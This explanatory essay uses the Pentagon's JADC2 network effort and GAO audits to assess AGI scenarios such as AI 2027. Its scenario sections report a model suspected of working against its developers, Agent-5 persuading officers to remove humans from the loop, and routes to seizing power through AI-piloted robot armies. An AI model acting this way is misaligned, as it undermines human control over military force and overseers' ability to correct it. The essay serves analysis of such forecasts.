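# JADC2 as a precedent for networking military AI

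## What command and control is, and what JADC2 set out to connect

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is an effort by the US Department of Defense, begun in 2019, to let the sensors, weapons and headquarters of all its services, such as the Army and the Navy, share data fast enough to act together. "All-domain" covers land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. In 2023 the department added "Combined" to the name to include allied forces, making it CJADC2. Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War. "JADC2" and "the Pentagon" remain the more convenient names.

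The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All Domain Command and Control Strategy*, from March 2022, describes JADC2 as an "overlay" on the programs that the services and defence agencies already run. Military planners said it would have no single program or budget line of its own, according to Hoehn (2022) in *Joint All-Domain Command and Control*, a background report for Congress. The Pentagon still asked for more than $1.4 billion for JADC2 activities in fiscal year 2025, according to *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 audit by the Government Accountability Office.

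JADC2's history is relevant to forecasts in which AI systems that outperform the best human experts direct armed forces within months of being created. Those systems would need either a network that carries data and orders across the whole force or a way to direct the force without one.

### Command, battle management and the kill chain

Command and control is a commander's exercise of authority over assigned forces, together with the people, procedures and equipment used to exercise it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) separates two questions. "Who commands forces?" is about authority, such as which officer may order a squadron to attack. "How do you command forces?" is about equipment, including the sensors that gather data, the computers that process it and the radios that send decisions to the field. JADC2 mostly addresses the second question. But a network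 that carries data from an Army sensor to a Navy ship soon raises the first one too, because US commanders have traditionally held authority within one domain, and analysts have asked who would make decisions across all of them.

GAO treats battle management as the part of command and control that involves managing activities in an operational environment based on existing commands and guidance. For example, a commander exercises command by deciding to destroy the missile batteries along a stretch of coast before a landing. The controllers who then assign aircraft to particular batteries, and keep the aircraft clear of friendly fire on the way, are doing battle management.

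The kill chain is the sequence of finding a target, tracking it, choosing whether and how to attack it, striking it, and assessing the result. Sensors find targets and weapons strike them. Targeting, which comes in between, is the command-and-control work of selecting and ranking targets and matching a response to each. A sensor-to-shooter link is the path that carries data from the system that detects a target to a weapon that can act on the data.

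Delay in the middle of the chain matters more for some targets than for others. A bridge will still be there next week, but a truck-mounted missile launcher may drive off minutes after firing. Hoehn notes that under US doctrine commanders plan air operations 72 to 96 hours ahead, and that Pentagon officials expect future wars to require decisions within hours, minutes or possibly seconds. Crews can respond faster to a target that appears during a planning cycle, but problems arise when the response has to pass from one service to another.

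### One target, two routes

Suppose an Army radar on an island detects an enemy missile boat, and the weapon best placed to sink it is on a Navy destroyer. The working methods in this example are those that GAO and Hoehn describe.

The radar's data appears on the Army system's own display in an operations centre, a headquarters where a commander's staff collect information and pass it on. Satellite imagery is on a second display, intelligence reports on a third, and the positions of friendly ships on a fourth. An analyst reads the boat's position off the first screen, checks the others to see whether any other source has detected it, and types the result by hand into another system. The nickname for this is the "swivel chair" method. Analysts retype the data partly because it may carry different levels of secrecy, and a secret report may have to stay on certain networks. The systems also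 store their data in different structures and formats, so one cannot simply read another's files.

Once the staff know what the boat is, they have to find a weapon that can hit it. Land, air and maritime forces each have their own commander, who draws up a separate plan from the overall commander's intent. Hoehn describes this planning as relying on many people and few computer tools, with coordination often done by telephone. So an officer on the land staff calls the maritime staff, reads out the boat's position and asks whether a ship can strike it. The maritime staff enter the position in their own system, check it, and take the request to a commander with the authority to order the strike. By the time the destroyer gets its order, the boat has moved, and someone has to get a new position from the radar.

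Defence against attack can involve the same relay. Military Embedded Systems' *Connected combat* (2025) gives the example of an Army radar spotting incoming missiles, with minutes going by while operators pass the warning over radio calls and secure channels to Navy ships and Air Force interceptors. Officials at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, told GAO about a similar process in planning, in which planners got one set of information from operational staff and another from logistics staff, then combined the two in documents and slide decks to work out whether a plan was feasible.

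Under JADC2 the missile boat would take a different route, which the Pentagon's strategy divides into "sense", "make sense" and "act".

In the sensing stage, the radar sends its detection straight onto a shared network in a form that other systems can read, so nobody has to retype it. To make sense of the detection, software combines it with data from satellites and drones, identifies the boat, and works out which weapons could reach it. This stage needs artificial intelligence and machine learning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Announces Classified JADC2 Implementation Plan, Unclassified Strategy*, because it involves processing massive amounts of data directly from the sensors. The software then recommends what to use against the boat, which might be the destroyer's missile, a jammer or a cyber attack. The commander looks at one picture instead of four and decides.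 To act on that decision, the commander sends the order over the network to the destroyer, along with the boat's current position, and sensors then report whether the strike worked.

Pentagon officials like to compare JADC2 to Uber. Uber has one app for riders and another for drivers. Its algorithm uses their positions to find the best match based on distance, travel time and other factors, then gives the driver directions. In JADC2, the target corresponds to the rider and the weapon to the driver. The comparison omits that Uber sends its data over existing cellular and Wi-Fi links, whereas the Pentagon has to provide its own links that work at sea and under attack.

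In most official descriptions of JADC2, a person still gives the order. GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) gives the example of an aircraft that identifies a threat and automatically sends the data to a carrier strike group, whose commander then orders surface ships to attack. The military has said it intends to keep humans involved throughout its decision-making. Some analysts have asked how much human involvement JADC2 could allow if decisions had to be made in real time.

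JADC2's aim was broad from the start. Vergun (2022), in *DOD Officials Discuss Advancements in Joint All-Domain Command, Control*, describes it as connecting any sensor to any shooter in any domain, a formula the Pentagon has since revised. The Army's account of June 2026 is similar. *Connecting the battlefield* (Mills and Rosario, 2026) describes a "data integration layer" that would take a detection from a satellite, a drone or a ground radar, fuse it with other intelligence, and deliver it to the best-placed jet, ship or ground unit. The requirements the Pentagon settled on in October 2024 cover more than shooting. They fall into four groups: a shared picture of events, planning, the direction of forces, and operations with allies. One of the twelve functions within these groups is to compare the number of people a commander needs in an area with the number available.

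### Who buys, who fights and who coordinates

The services organize, train and equip forces, but eleven combatant commands direct operations. The Army provides infantry battalions, for example, and the Air Force provides fighter squadrons. Traditionally, each service has also developed its own tactical network, which could not exchange data with the others'. Seven of the combatant commands are responsible for regions of the world, and four for work that crosses regions, such as transport. The *Defense Primer* (2021) on commanding US military operations explains that by law the chain of command runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commanders, with the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as an intermediary. In the missile boat case, the Army bought the radar and the Navy bought the destroyer, but a combatant commander has to make them work together.

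Combatant commands also develop some of their own tools, such as Indo-Pacific Command's Joint Fires Network, a prototype that gives planners a common picture of targets for strikes involving multiple services and allies. Some of the data commanders need comes from the Intelligence Community, eighteen organizations that include the National Security Agency and the services' own intelligence branches. These organizations use different data standards from the rest of the Pentagon.

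Requirements come from the Joint Staff, which works for the Chairman. Its J6 directorate defines what command, control, cyber and communications equipment must do. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of generals and admirals under the Vice Chairman, approves and ranks joint requirements. In April 2022 the council directed the Army, Navy and Air Force departments to follow a common reference architecture (an agreed high-level design, with standards for exchanging data) as they developed their parts of JADC2.

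The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Deputy Secretary of Defense created in 2022, is responsible for experiments. Roughly every three months it runs a Global Information Dominance Experiment (GIDE), in which staff try out software on operational networks with live data. Each event continues from the previous one, and officials had counted twelve by the time of GAO's 2025 audit. The CDAO has also connected two large data systems so that planners can see supply problems while changing a plan. At Central Command, this replaces slide decks.

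The body devoted entirely to JADC2 is a cross-functional team, which the Deputy Secretary chartered in January 2020. Its members are generals, admirals and civilians of equivalent rank. According to Breaking Defense (2022), they come from the combatant commands, the services, the defence agencies, the Joint Staff and the staff of the Secretary of Defense. The CDAO and the deputy director of J6 co-chair the team. It writes the strategy documents, tracks milestones, and has working groups on matters such as data formats. Its charter lets it recommend how the Pentagon should allocate resources, and a more senior board under the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman advises on the decisions. The team does not control the funds, which sit in many separate programs across the services and agencies.

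Each of the three military departments has its own JADC2 effort. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System began as a replacement for an ageing radar aircraft, but in 2019 it became a plan for a digital network to connect Air Force and Space Force sensors, systems and weapons. The Army uses Project Convergence, a series of large experiments first held in 2020, to test ways of linking its equipment with that of the other services and of allies. The Navy's Project Overmatch is largely classified. Since October 2020, it has been developing the networks, data tools and software to link ships with one another and with Army and Air Force equipment.

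### Milestones, 2019 to 2026

- July 2019: The Joint Requirements Oversight Council defines the first overall goals for JADC2.
- January 2020: The Deputy Secretary of Defense charters the cross-functional team.
- March 2022: Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signs the implementation plan, according to Seapower's *DoD Announces Release of JADC2 Implementation Plan* (2022).
- 2023: The Pentagon adds "Combined" to the name, as a signal to allies, according to Demarest (2023), in *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials*.
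- February 2024: The Pentagon declares a "minimum viable capability", or first usable version, a step covered by Demarest (2024), in *Pentagon’s CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say*.
- October 2024: The cross-functional team completes the document that sets out JADC2's twelve functions.
- March 2026: Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg orders that the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining data and choosing targets, become a program of record (an effort with its own continuing budget line) by the end of September, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).
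- October 2026: The Army awards the company Anduril up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend its Next Generation Command and Control system to more units, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026).
- October 2026: The Marine Corps moves to widen access to Maven across the service, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*.

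## What AGI scenarios assume about military command networks

An AGI scenario is a story about the future, with dates for its events, in which AI reaches human ability across most kinds of work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and then surpasses it. JADC2 can help test the claim, made in some of these scenarios, that a superhuman AI (one that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) will direct a major power's armed forces within months of being created.

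The claim is about the time between the arrival of superhuman AI and its use to run military operations. JADC2's record is relevant to how long that would take, because the Pentagon has spent seven years trying to build the kind of connections such an AI would use. It doesn't help predict when superhuman AI will arrive. The two forecasts are separate, so someone could expect superhuman AI next year and still think it would take a decade to connect it to the destroyers.

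### *AI 2027*, date by date

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, gives unusually specific dates. The group of forecasters, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models run from Agent-0 to Agent-5, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It splits into two endings in October 2027. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues with a model that some of its own researchers suspect of working against them, and in the "slowdown" ending, it stops to reassess.

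In "AI 2027", the Pentagon starts buying more from OpenBrain in late 2026, for cyber operations, data analysis and research. Integration is slow at this stage because of bureaucracy and the procurement process. In a footnote, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland specify a flexible type of contract with a high-priority rating, but they are "not at all confident" in that detail and included it to make the scenario concrete.

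In the AI 2027 scenario, the fictional US company OpenBrain shows its Agent-2 model to defence officials in February 2027, and they are most interested in its hacking ability. China then steals the model, and the President orders cyberattacks on the Chinese AI company DeepCent, but they do little damage. In May, the government requires OpenBrain's staff to get security clearances within two months, and officials speed up the process so that most staff get them in time.

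In the scenario AI 2027, AI is doing most of the research at the fictional company OpenBrain by August 2027. The President is worried and asks, among other things, whether it is completely safe to integrate these systems into military command-and-control networks. OpenBrain reassures him. According to a footnote, the military has not yet integrated the latest models, but it has tried older ones in data analysis and surveillance and has many plans for further integration.

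In the AI 2027 scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 as Agent-5. Cabinet-level officials, powerful members of Congress and military leaders can talk to it directly, and some copies run on extra-secure computers to handle classified information. Lower-ranking military personnel can choose from a menu of software that Agent-5 has designed. At this point, generals consult Agent-5 but still give the orders.

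The move towards command comes in a chapter set in mid-2028, when Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using AI to build new drones and missiles and to prepare a nuclear first strike. Agent-5 promises weapons to match them within a few months. Senior officers put aside their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop and speed up its deployment across the armed forces and the arms industry. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. By 2029 both countries have insect-sized drones that can poison infantry, bird-sized drones to hunt the insects, and new missiles and interceptors. The two countries then make a deal and never fight each other, so the story never tests the new command arrangements.

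In *AI 2027*, the decision to take humans out of the loop comes roughly six months after superintelligence and about ten months after the President's question. *AI 2027* gives no date for completing the integration that would have to follow, does not describe the network that would carry Agent-5's orders, and does not mention JADC2. The AI Futures Project's short version of the race ending covers this step in one sentence, in which the government deploys AI "aggressively throughout the military and policymakers" to improve decisions and efficiency.

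AI 2027 doesn't estimate how quickly Agent-5 could be connected to an existing brigade or ship, though it does make an estimate for a similar problem. It estimates that superintelligences could convert factories to robot production about five times faster than countries converted theirs in the Second World War, because the AIs would direct the whole process, down to telling individual workers what to install. The scenario describes slow military integration in late 2026 but doesn't return to it. By 2028 the only obstacle it mentions is the officers' discomfort, which they overcome because of the threat from China.

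A footnote to the 2028 passage lists ideas for what Agent-5 could offer the military. Its case for command and control is that Agent-5 has proved the best strategist in every wargame and simulation. Those wins are good evidence of judgement, but they show very little about whether a real destroyer would receive an order, because a simulation gives the player each unit's position in a readable form and then carries out the player's moves.

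### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds a series of more transparent models, Safer-1 to Safer-4. The military developments still come in 2028. In February the President asks Safer-3 about geopolitics. Safer-4, a superintelligence, follows in April. By May, new factories are producing robots, many of them drones and missiles, and the Pentagon has first priority. The AI Futures Project describes this robot army as much smaller than the human armies but far more advanced.

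By June 2028 China has integrated its AI into its military. Neither ending comes closer to a finished integration, and the scenario does not describe which Chinese systems the AI runs or how it reached them.

A passage on how someone might seize power describes an expectation that the military will soon deploy armies of drones and robots, designed and piloted by the AIs in OpenBrain's data centres or their direct successors. Once such an army is stronger than the human one, whoever controls the AI would hold hard power. This route to military command differs from taking over today's forces. The designers of a new robot army could give every machine the same data format from the start, so they would never have to make an Army radar work with a Navy missile, although the older forces would still exist and use their old radios.

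The same passage raises the question of whom a military AI obeys. A President could claim the right as commander-in-chief to command such systems directly. Orders now run through the Secretary of Defense and the combatant commanders, so an AI that answered to the President alone would bypass them. The forecasters suggest that developers could instead train military AI to follow its best reading of the law, or to stay out of constitutional crises.

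### Other accounts of AI in war

In *AI 2027*, officers grant permission once they are frightened enough. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from Marine Corps University, includes a scenario with similar dates but a much stricter legal limit. In 2027 China announces its own AGI, and the US government takes emergency powers to seize OpenAI's systems and others like them. Exceptional technological advances follow from 2028 to 2030 as the government applies AGI to major national problems. The scenario's regulations forbid any AGI to harm a human being of any nationality, so an AGI could not lawfully order a strike on a crewed missile boat, however good the network was.

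The motive for handing over command is much the same in nonfiction. SCSP's *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* (2024), a paper from an American think tank, starts from the view that US forces will fail, especially against China or Russia, unless they adopt AI widely. It tests that view against three possible futures for AI-enhanced command and control: revolution, regression and evolution. Neither ending of *AI 2027* allows for regression. The paper also uses a longer time scale, quoting a 2021 warning from the National Security Commission on AI, a US government advisory body, about what the country must do to win "in the coming decades".

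AI could also transform war without commanding anything. OpenAI considers a hypothetical in which, by 2030, AI makes research on undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have made about a century of progress at the old rate. The US Navy plans to buy twelve Columbia-class nuclear submarines, which must be hard to find to be an effective deterrent. Advances in detection would make them vulnerable before the last one was first deployed, even if no AI could issue an order. JADC2's record is of little use in judging such forecasts, although the Pentagon would still have to buy and install whatever the research produced.

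### How the dates have moved

When the group began writing *AI 2027*, its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median, as Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). A forecaster's median is the date by which they think an event has a 50% chance of having happened. According to a note the group added in November 2025, 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI at the time of publication, but the medians were somewhat later.

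Since then the estimates have moved in both directions. In July 2025 the group revised its model, which made its median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but faster and more cheaply. The story has that milestone in March 2027. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. This slightly different milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The project's "Q2" update reported slightly shorter timelines still.

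According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommended scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Without their intervention, it would have arrived in 2030, two to three years later than in *AI 2027*.

If the military steps moved with the coding milestone, officers would take humans out of the loop around autumn 2029 instead of mid-2028. If the steps followed six months after superintelligence in 2030, officers would do this in 2030 or 2031. The 2029 date is probably too early by Kokotajlo and Lifland's reasoning. They expect a late coding milestone to lengthen the later stages too, since it would be a sign that the whole problem is harder than they thought.

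Industry leaders disagree by a similar margin about when AGI will arrive. An essay in Small Wars Journal on how AGI would fight a conflict lists some of their predictions: 2029 or 2030 from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, before 2030 from Sam Altman of OpenAI, and possibly 2026 or early 2027 from Elon Musk and from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. These dates don't cover putting AGI in charge of a fleet, which is a separate task.

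If AGI arrives later, the Pentagon has more time to connect its systems beforehand, which makes the military part of the scenario more plausible. The later date still doesn't explain how the remaining work would fit into six months.

### Five conditions for AI to direct the forces

"AI directs the forces" bundles together several things that could happen years apart. For it to be true of a whole military, five conditions have to hold:

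1. The AI can read data from all the services.
2. It can form a picture of events and a plan.
3. It has permission to issue orders.
4. Its orders reach units and weapons in a form they can use.
5. The links survive enemy attack.

In the earlier missile boat example, the AI needs the Army radar's track and whatever is on the staff's other displays, despite their different formats and levels of secrecy. The secure computers in *AI 2027* solve part of this problem by giving Agent-5 somewhere to work on classified material, but somebody still has to get the radar data to it.

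Forming a picture and a plan means working out whether the boat is hostile, which weapons can reach it, and whether striking it fits with everything else the force is doing. Superhuman AI would be good at this almost by definition, and this is the condition that *AI 2027* supports best. The AI would still depend on its data, and if the boat's last known position is twenty minutes old, even a superintelligence would have to guess where the boat is now.

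An AI system needs two kinds of permission. One is an authority to operate, the formal security approval required to run on a military network. The other is the power to give orders, which must be delegated by a commander who holds it. An Army general who trusts the AI completely still cannot give it authority over a Navy ship that someone else commands. *AI 2027* represents both requirements only through the officers' discomfort.

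Different units need orders in different forms. An infantry platoon can take an order by voice over the radio. Ships and aircraft exchange tracks and orders over data links, which are radio networks with fixed message formats. The receiving computer cannot act on a message in a format it does not recognise. The destroyer's crew could read an order off a screen and type it in, but that would bring back the old delay.

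Finally, an enemy will try to jam, hack or destroy the links. This is a particular problem in these scenarios because the AI runs in large data centres far from the fighting. *AI 2027* has two partial answers. Its footnotes include an attack drone that needs no signal. The robots in its slowdown ending are smarter than humans while online, and when they lose the connection they fall back on smaller built-in AIs that are clever enough for "most simple jobs". A force that kept fighting this way would be directed by AI well short of superintelligence.

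The military could meet all five conditions for a single drone unit years before it met them for the joint force, so a forecast that AI will "direct the military" needs to specify how much of the military AI would direct, which *AI 2027* does not do. JADC2 is weaker evidence on permission than on some of the other conditions, because the Pentagon has not tried to give an AI general authority to command. On permission it offers only indirect evidence, such as how long it takes to get ordinary software approved.

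### Advising and commanding

An AI that advises gives its recommendation to a human commander, who decides and passes on the order, while an AI that commands sends orders to units itself, without a person approving each one. Advising requires only that the AI can read enough data and form a plan. In the missile boat case, the AI could tell the commander to use the destroyer, and an officer could then relay the order by telephone. This would be slow, but it would work with the equipment the US military had before JADC2. The December 2027 consultations in *AI 2027* therefore require much less from the network than the 2028 deployment.

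*Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that when AI in JADC2 filters and ranks incoming information, it shapes which options a commander sees. The commander still chooses, but only from the options left after the software's filtering.

In a related analysis, INSS distinguishes three positions for the human. A human "in the loop" decides whether to act, which keeps legal responsibility clear and helps control escalation. A human "on the loop" supervises while the machine takes the initiative, and can intervene. A human "near the loop" influences how the machine frames a situation and what thresholds it uses. INSS recommends using all three together because they suit different phases of a conflict. *AI 2027* does not specify whether the officers who accept "taking humans out of the loop"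 are moving to supervision or giving up control entirely.

By mid-2028 in the race ending, Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. It is close to being in command, even if people relay every order by hand. An AI that planned air operations days in advance would lose little by waiting for staff to pass the plan on, but the same delay could let a mobile missile launcher escape. JADC2's slow progress is therefore a weak objection to a scenario in which AI steers a war through generals who trust it, but a much stronger one to a scenario in which AI itself aims the existing weapons of every service.

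## The case that military networks will lag years behind AI

On the slow view, even if superhuman AI arrives on the dates given in *AI 2027*, the military could take years longer to build a network through which the AI could direct the joint force. Most of the evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and published reports in 2020, 2023 and 2025 on the Pentagon's effort to build such a network. The reports were about what the Pentagon was building, what it would cost and when it would be ready, rather than about AGI, and each time GAO found large gaps in the answers.

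The case for a long lag rests on slow decisions as well as difficult engineering. Much of the delay GAO describes came while officials were still deciding which systems to connect and what the network should do. More capable AI might not shorten that stage, because the decisions belong to people in separate organisations with separate budgets. If it doesn't, JADC2's first seven years are a fair guide to how long such decisions would take even after superhuman AI arrived.

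### A goal that kept changing

The Pentagon originally promoted JADC2 as connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter". Taken literally, this would require a vast number of links that nobody needs, such as one from a submarine's sonar to an infantry mortar crew. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard the idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. The original goal did at least describe a finished network, so someone could have counted the sensors and weapons still to be connected.

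The descriptions that replaced it are vaguer. GAO collected several from documents written between 2020 and 2024 by the cross-functional team that coordinates JADC2. They define JADC2 as a "warfighting function", as the ability to connect sensors and data to decision-makers, and as "the art and science of decision-making". GAO pointed out in a note that US doctrine already has seven joint functions, including command and control. The team also listed things that JADC2 is not, including a noun, a program of record, a single platform, "primarily sensor-to-shooter" and "a concept with a singular defined end-state".

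The goal grew even larger in 2023, when the Pentagon added allies and changed the name to reflect this. Much of the added work is outside the Pentagon's control because, according to GAO, it has very little influence over the data standards its allies use.

The October 2024 document, which lists 12 functions in four groups, was the most specific version so far. Under it, JADC2 systems should be able, for example, to track a target as it moves between domains, generate possible courses of action and select the best, manage rules of engagement, and pass orders down to subordinate commanders. Officials in the military departments told GAO they supported the document, and GAO said it set a clearer goal than anything before it. But the functions, as GAO lists them, include no quantities. To judge whether the Pentagon can maintain "persistent tracking of targets", someone would have to specify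 how many targets, over what area, and how often the system may lose one.

Officials can't measure progress toward a goal that has no defined end state. Suppose an experiment links the Army radar from the earlier example to the Navy destroyer. If the plan called for 500 such links by 2030, officials could work out how many remained and whether they were adding them fast enough. Without such a target, they can report each new link as a success, but they can't tell how much work is left or whether it is behind schedule.

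In August 2022, the JADC2 cross-functional team's documents showed almost all the critical tasks in its implementation plan on schedule, according to GAO. One office, for instance, had to deliver standards for exchanging data between machines by early 2022, and delivered a first version in February. Yet the Pentagon had not identified which existing systems would contribute to JADC2 or which new ones it needed, and it had no overall cost or schedule. The team's inventory of JADC2 efforts was also unreliable. It covered any system with at least half of its planned funding related to command and control, but the military departments interpreted the definition of JADC2 differently when they listed their systems.

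Without a measure of JADC2's progress, nobody can show precisely how slow it has been, which is also a problem for the argument that military networks will lag years behind AI. Individual programs provide better evidence on speed, because their managers promised particular products by particular dates.

### The Advanced Battle Management System

The Air Force's contribution to JADC2, the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), has the best-documented history. When planning began in 2017, the Air Force wanted a successor to AWACS, a radar aircraft that detects and tracks other aircraft. Under the National Defense Strategy of January 2018, the services had to prepare to fight while under attack from an opponent such as China or Russia. Air Force leaders concluded that no single aircraft could do AWACS's job under those conditions. In December 2018 they cancelled the replacement for JSTARS,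 a radar aircraft that tracks vehicles on the ground, and expected ABMS to take over its work too.

By April 2019 the Air Force was describing the system to Congress as a network that would connect every sensor to every shooter. It never formally documented this change, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2020). A year later the system's only written requirements were still those of July 2018, which mostly dealt with replacing AWACS.

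The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) projected that the system would need about $51 million in fiscal year 2021, but the service later requested $302 million for that year. It made the request without a cost estimate for the whole effort, firm requirements, a plan for getting immature technologies ready in time, or an analysis of whether it could afford the result. GAO calls these four things together a business case, and has found that weapon programs without one are more likely to run late and over budget.

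Air Force officials expected the requirements to become clearer as they learned. They planned to split development into projects of four to six months, make contractors compete often, keep what worked and drop the rest. This is a sensible way to develop software, but it still needs some idea of what each project should achieve. One of the Air Force's 28 development areas, cloudONE, would store and process data at several classification levels, but its description didn't specify how much data it had to hold, how many people would use it or how fast data had to move. In December 2019 the Air Force tried out another of the 28, gatewayONE, in a joint exercise. Some data got across, but the exercise didn't directly test whether gatewayONE could let several platforms communicate through government-owned systems, which was its purpose.

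It was also unclear who was in charge. The Air Force created the post of Chief Architect to design the overall system and choose projects. But other executives ran the programs that would make up the system, and no document gave the architect power to change those programs' aims or timetables.

All of this happened despite attention from the top. Connecting Air Force weapons with those of the other services had been the Air Force's biggest priority since General David Goldfein became its chief of staff in 2016, according to C4ISRNet's *Is the Air Force’s Advanced Battle Management System program gearing up* (2020). Goldfein rejected GAO's criticism, objecting that it left out key classified information and that its findings were out of date by the time they appeared, Insinna (2020) reported in *Top Air Force general defends Advanced Battle Management System from critical report*. Outsiders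 can't check the claim about classified information. But the Air Force accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, and GAO's next audit gives some idea of whether the work was further along than the auditors had thought.

By January 2023 the Air Force had narrowed its plans to two main products. One was a communications system for the KC-46, a refuelling aircraft, which would relay data between F-35 fighters and command centres on the ground. The original plan had also included the F-22, another stealth fighter. The two fighters couldn't exchange data, partly because the Air Force had bought them with different communication systems. Officials dropped the F-22, partly because they expected it to have a smaller role. Technical problems, including trouble with the F-35's data links, had delayed the first two prototypes by almost a year, to fiscal year 2024. Cost estimators put the prototype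 work at $246.6 million.

The other product was software to combine air-defence data for the commands that protect North America. Officials expected to deliver a first version in September 2023, but eight months before that date they hadn't decided what it would do. The Air Force's cost estimators said this made it extremely hard to judge what developers could deliver in time. In three software releases, developers had moved programs onto a cloud network, tested them for faults and collected users' opinions, but had given operators nothing new.

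Management had changed repeatedly as well. In November 2020 the Air Force put its Rapid Capabilities Office in charge, and in September 2022 it moved the work to a new executive office for command, control, communications and battle management. GAO counted this as the third leadership restructure since 2018. By then the Air Force had allocated nearly $600 million and delivered no new capabilities, which GAO attributed partly to the changes in plans and management. The new head of the program promised to emphasize delivery more and keep the same direction. By February 2026 a successor held the post under a new title, "portfolio acquisition executive", according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

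This history is stronger evidence for the slow view than any complaint about definitions, because a service with money and strong backing from its top general produced nothing usable in about five years. But the history ends in January 2023, just before the Air Force expected its first deliveries. The program also lost much of that time to its own changes of plan, which another service might avoid.

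### What the combatant commands told GAO

GAO's 2025 audit covered the whole Pentagon and ran from December 2022 to April 2025. The auditors read classified and unclassified plans and interviewed officials from the services, the Joint Staff, the CDAO and all 11 combatant commands. The interviews with the combatant commands matter most here because those commands would have to fight with whatever JADC2 produced.

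Officials at several of the commands could not explain how their projects fitted into JADC2. Some, including officials at Indo-Pacific Command, whose area includes China, wanted guidance on what to prioritise when so many groups were working on the same problems in different ways. GAO listed separate data-sharing projects at eight of the commands, besides those of the services, the Missile Defense Agency and the intelligence agencies. It could not tell how much most of them contributed to the common goal.

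The cross-functional team had written plans. GAO listed seven kinds of document, from a reference architecture in 2020 to the 12 functions in 2024, but found that they provided no framework for guiding investment or tracking progress. Air Force officials and some combatant command officials said the documents hadn't changed how they thought about command and control.

The team could do little about this by itself. In the 2023 audit, officials from four of its working groups told GAO that the team lacked authority because the military departments didn't have to follow its recommendations. Its chair disagreed, saying he could take disputes to the board under the Deputy Secretary, but he said he lacked staff. An Air Force review recommended giving the JADC2 effort ten more people, a small number compared with the size of the organisations they would coordinate.

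Useful work in one part of the military didn't spread to others. The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, produced 62 software updates in ten months during a recent deployment. Its officials told GAO that other organisations would find its method hard to copy because nobody had written formal guidelines. GAO also found obstacles, such as excessive secrecy, that no office seemed to be working to remove. JADC2's leaders said these were beyond their remit. GAO concluded that if the services and commands kept working largely in isolation, the Pentagon would probably achieve JADC2 "much more slowly and inefficiently, if at all".

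GAO recommended that the Pentagon set up a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress, share lessons from experiments and operations, and identify and deal with the main obstacles. The Pentagon partly agreed with the first recommendation and agreed with the other two. In late July 2026, GAO still listed all three as open. GAO updates a recommendation only after confirming what an agency did, so the Pentagon may have acted without the listing changing, but GAO had confirmed nothing in fifteen months.

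GAO audited how well the Pentagon coordinated its work, and a badly coordinated organisation can still build useful things. GAO credited the CDAO's experiments with real improvements at Central Command, and it published its report almost a year before the order to make Maven a program of record. The audit is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon had no common plan in early 2025, but weaker evidence about how much of a network it could build without one.

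### Earlier networks

The Pentagon had tried to build a unified network before JADC2. The 2025 audit begins by noting that efforts to connect systems or build unified networks "have often been unsuccessful". The objection to JADC2 dates from 2006, when GAO reported on the Global Information Grid, an earlier plan for a worldwide military network. The title of that report, which the audit cites, describes the Pentagon's management approach as "Not Well-Suited" to developing such a network.

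The Grid needed a layer in space, the Transformational Satellite Communications System, to give deployed troops something like a fast internet connection for surveillance data. Each satellite had to combine several complex technologies that nobody had put into a single satellite before. The schedule was aggressive, the technologies weren't ready, and costs grew significantly. The Pentagon cancelled the satellites in 2009.

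The Joint Tactical Radio System was an attempt to solve the problem at the other end, with the radios troops used. The radio's functions would depend on software, and the government would own its open design, so that the services could talk to one another and get data directly from battlefield sensors. This program, too, relied on technologies that weren't ready in time. After delays and rising costs, the Pentagon restructured it and settled for a radio that did less.

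The Army's Future Combat Systems program was larger still, with plans for 18 kinds of manned and unmanned systems connected by one communications network. The program ended in 2011, partly because critical technologies hadn't matured fast enough for the Army to integrate them.

In 2020 the Pentagon's Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation compared the Advanced Battle Management System with similar past programs. According to GAO, the office's analysts rated the new system high-risk and noted that it would be larger in scope than any one of the earlier programs. They could not conclude that the Air Force would overcome the problems those programs had faced. Air Force officials replied that they would avoid those problems by using only mature technology. GAO responded that the officials had not yet identified the technologies they needed, so they couldn't know whether those were mature.

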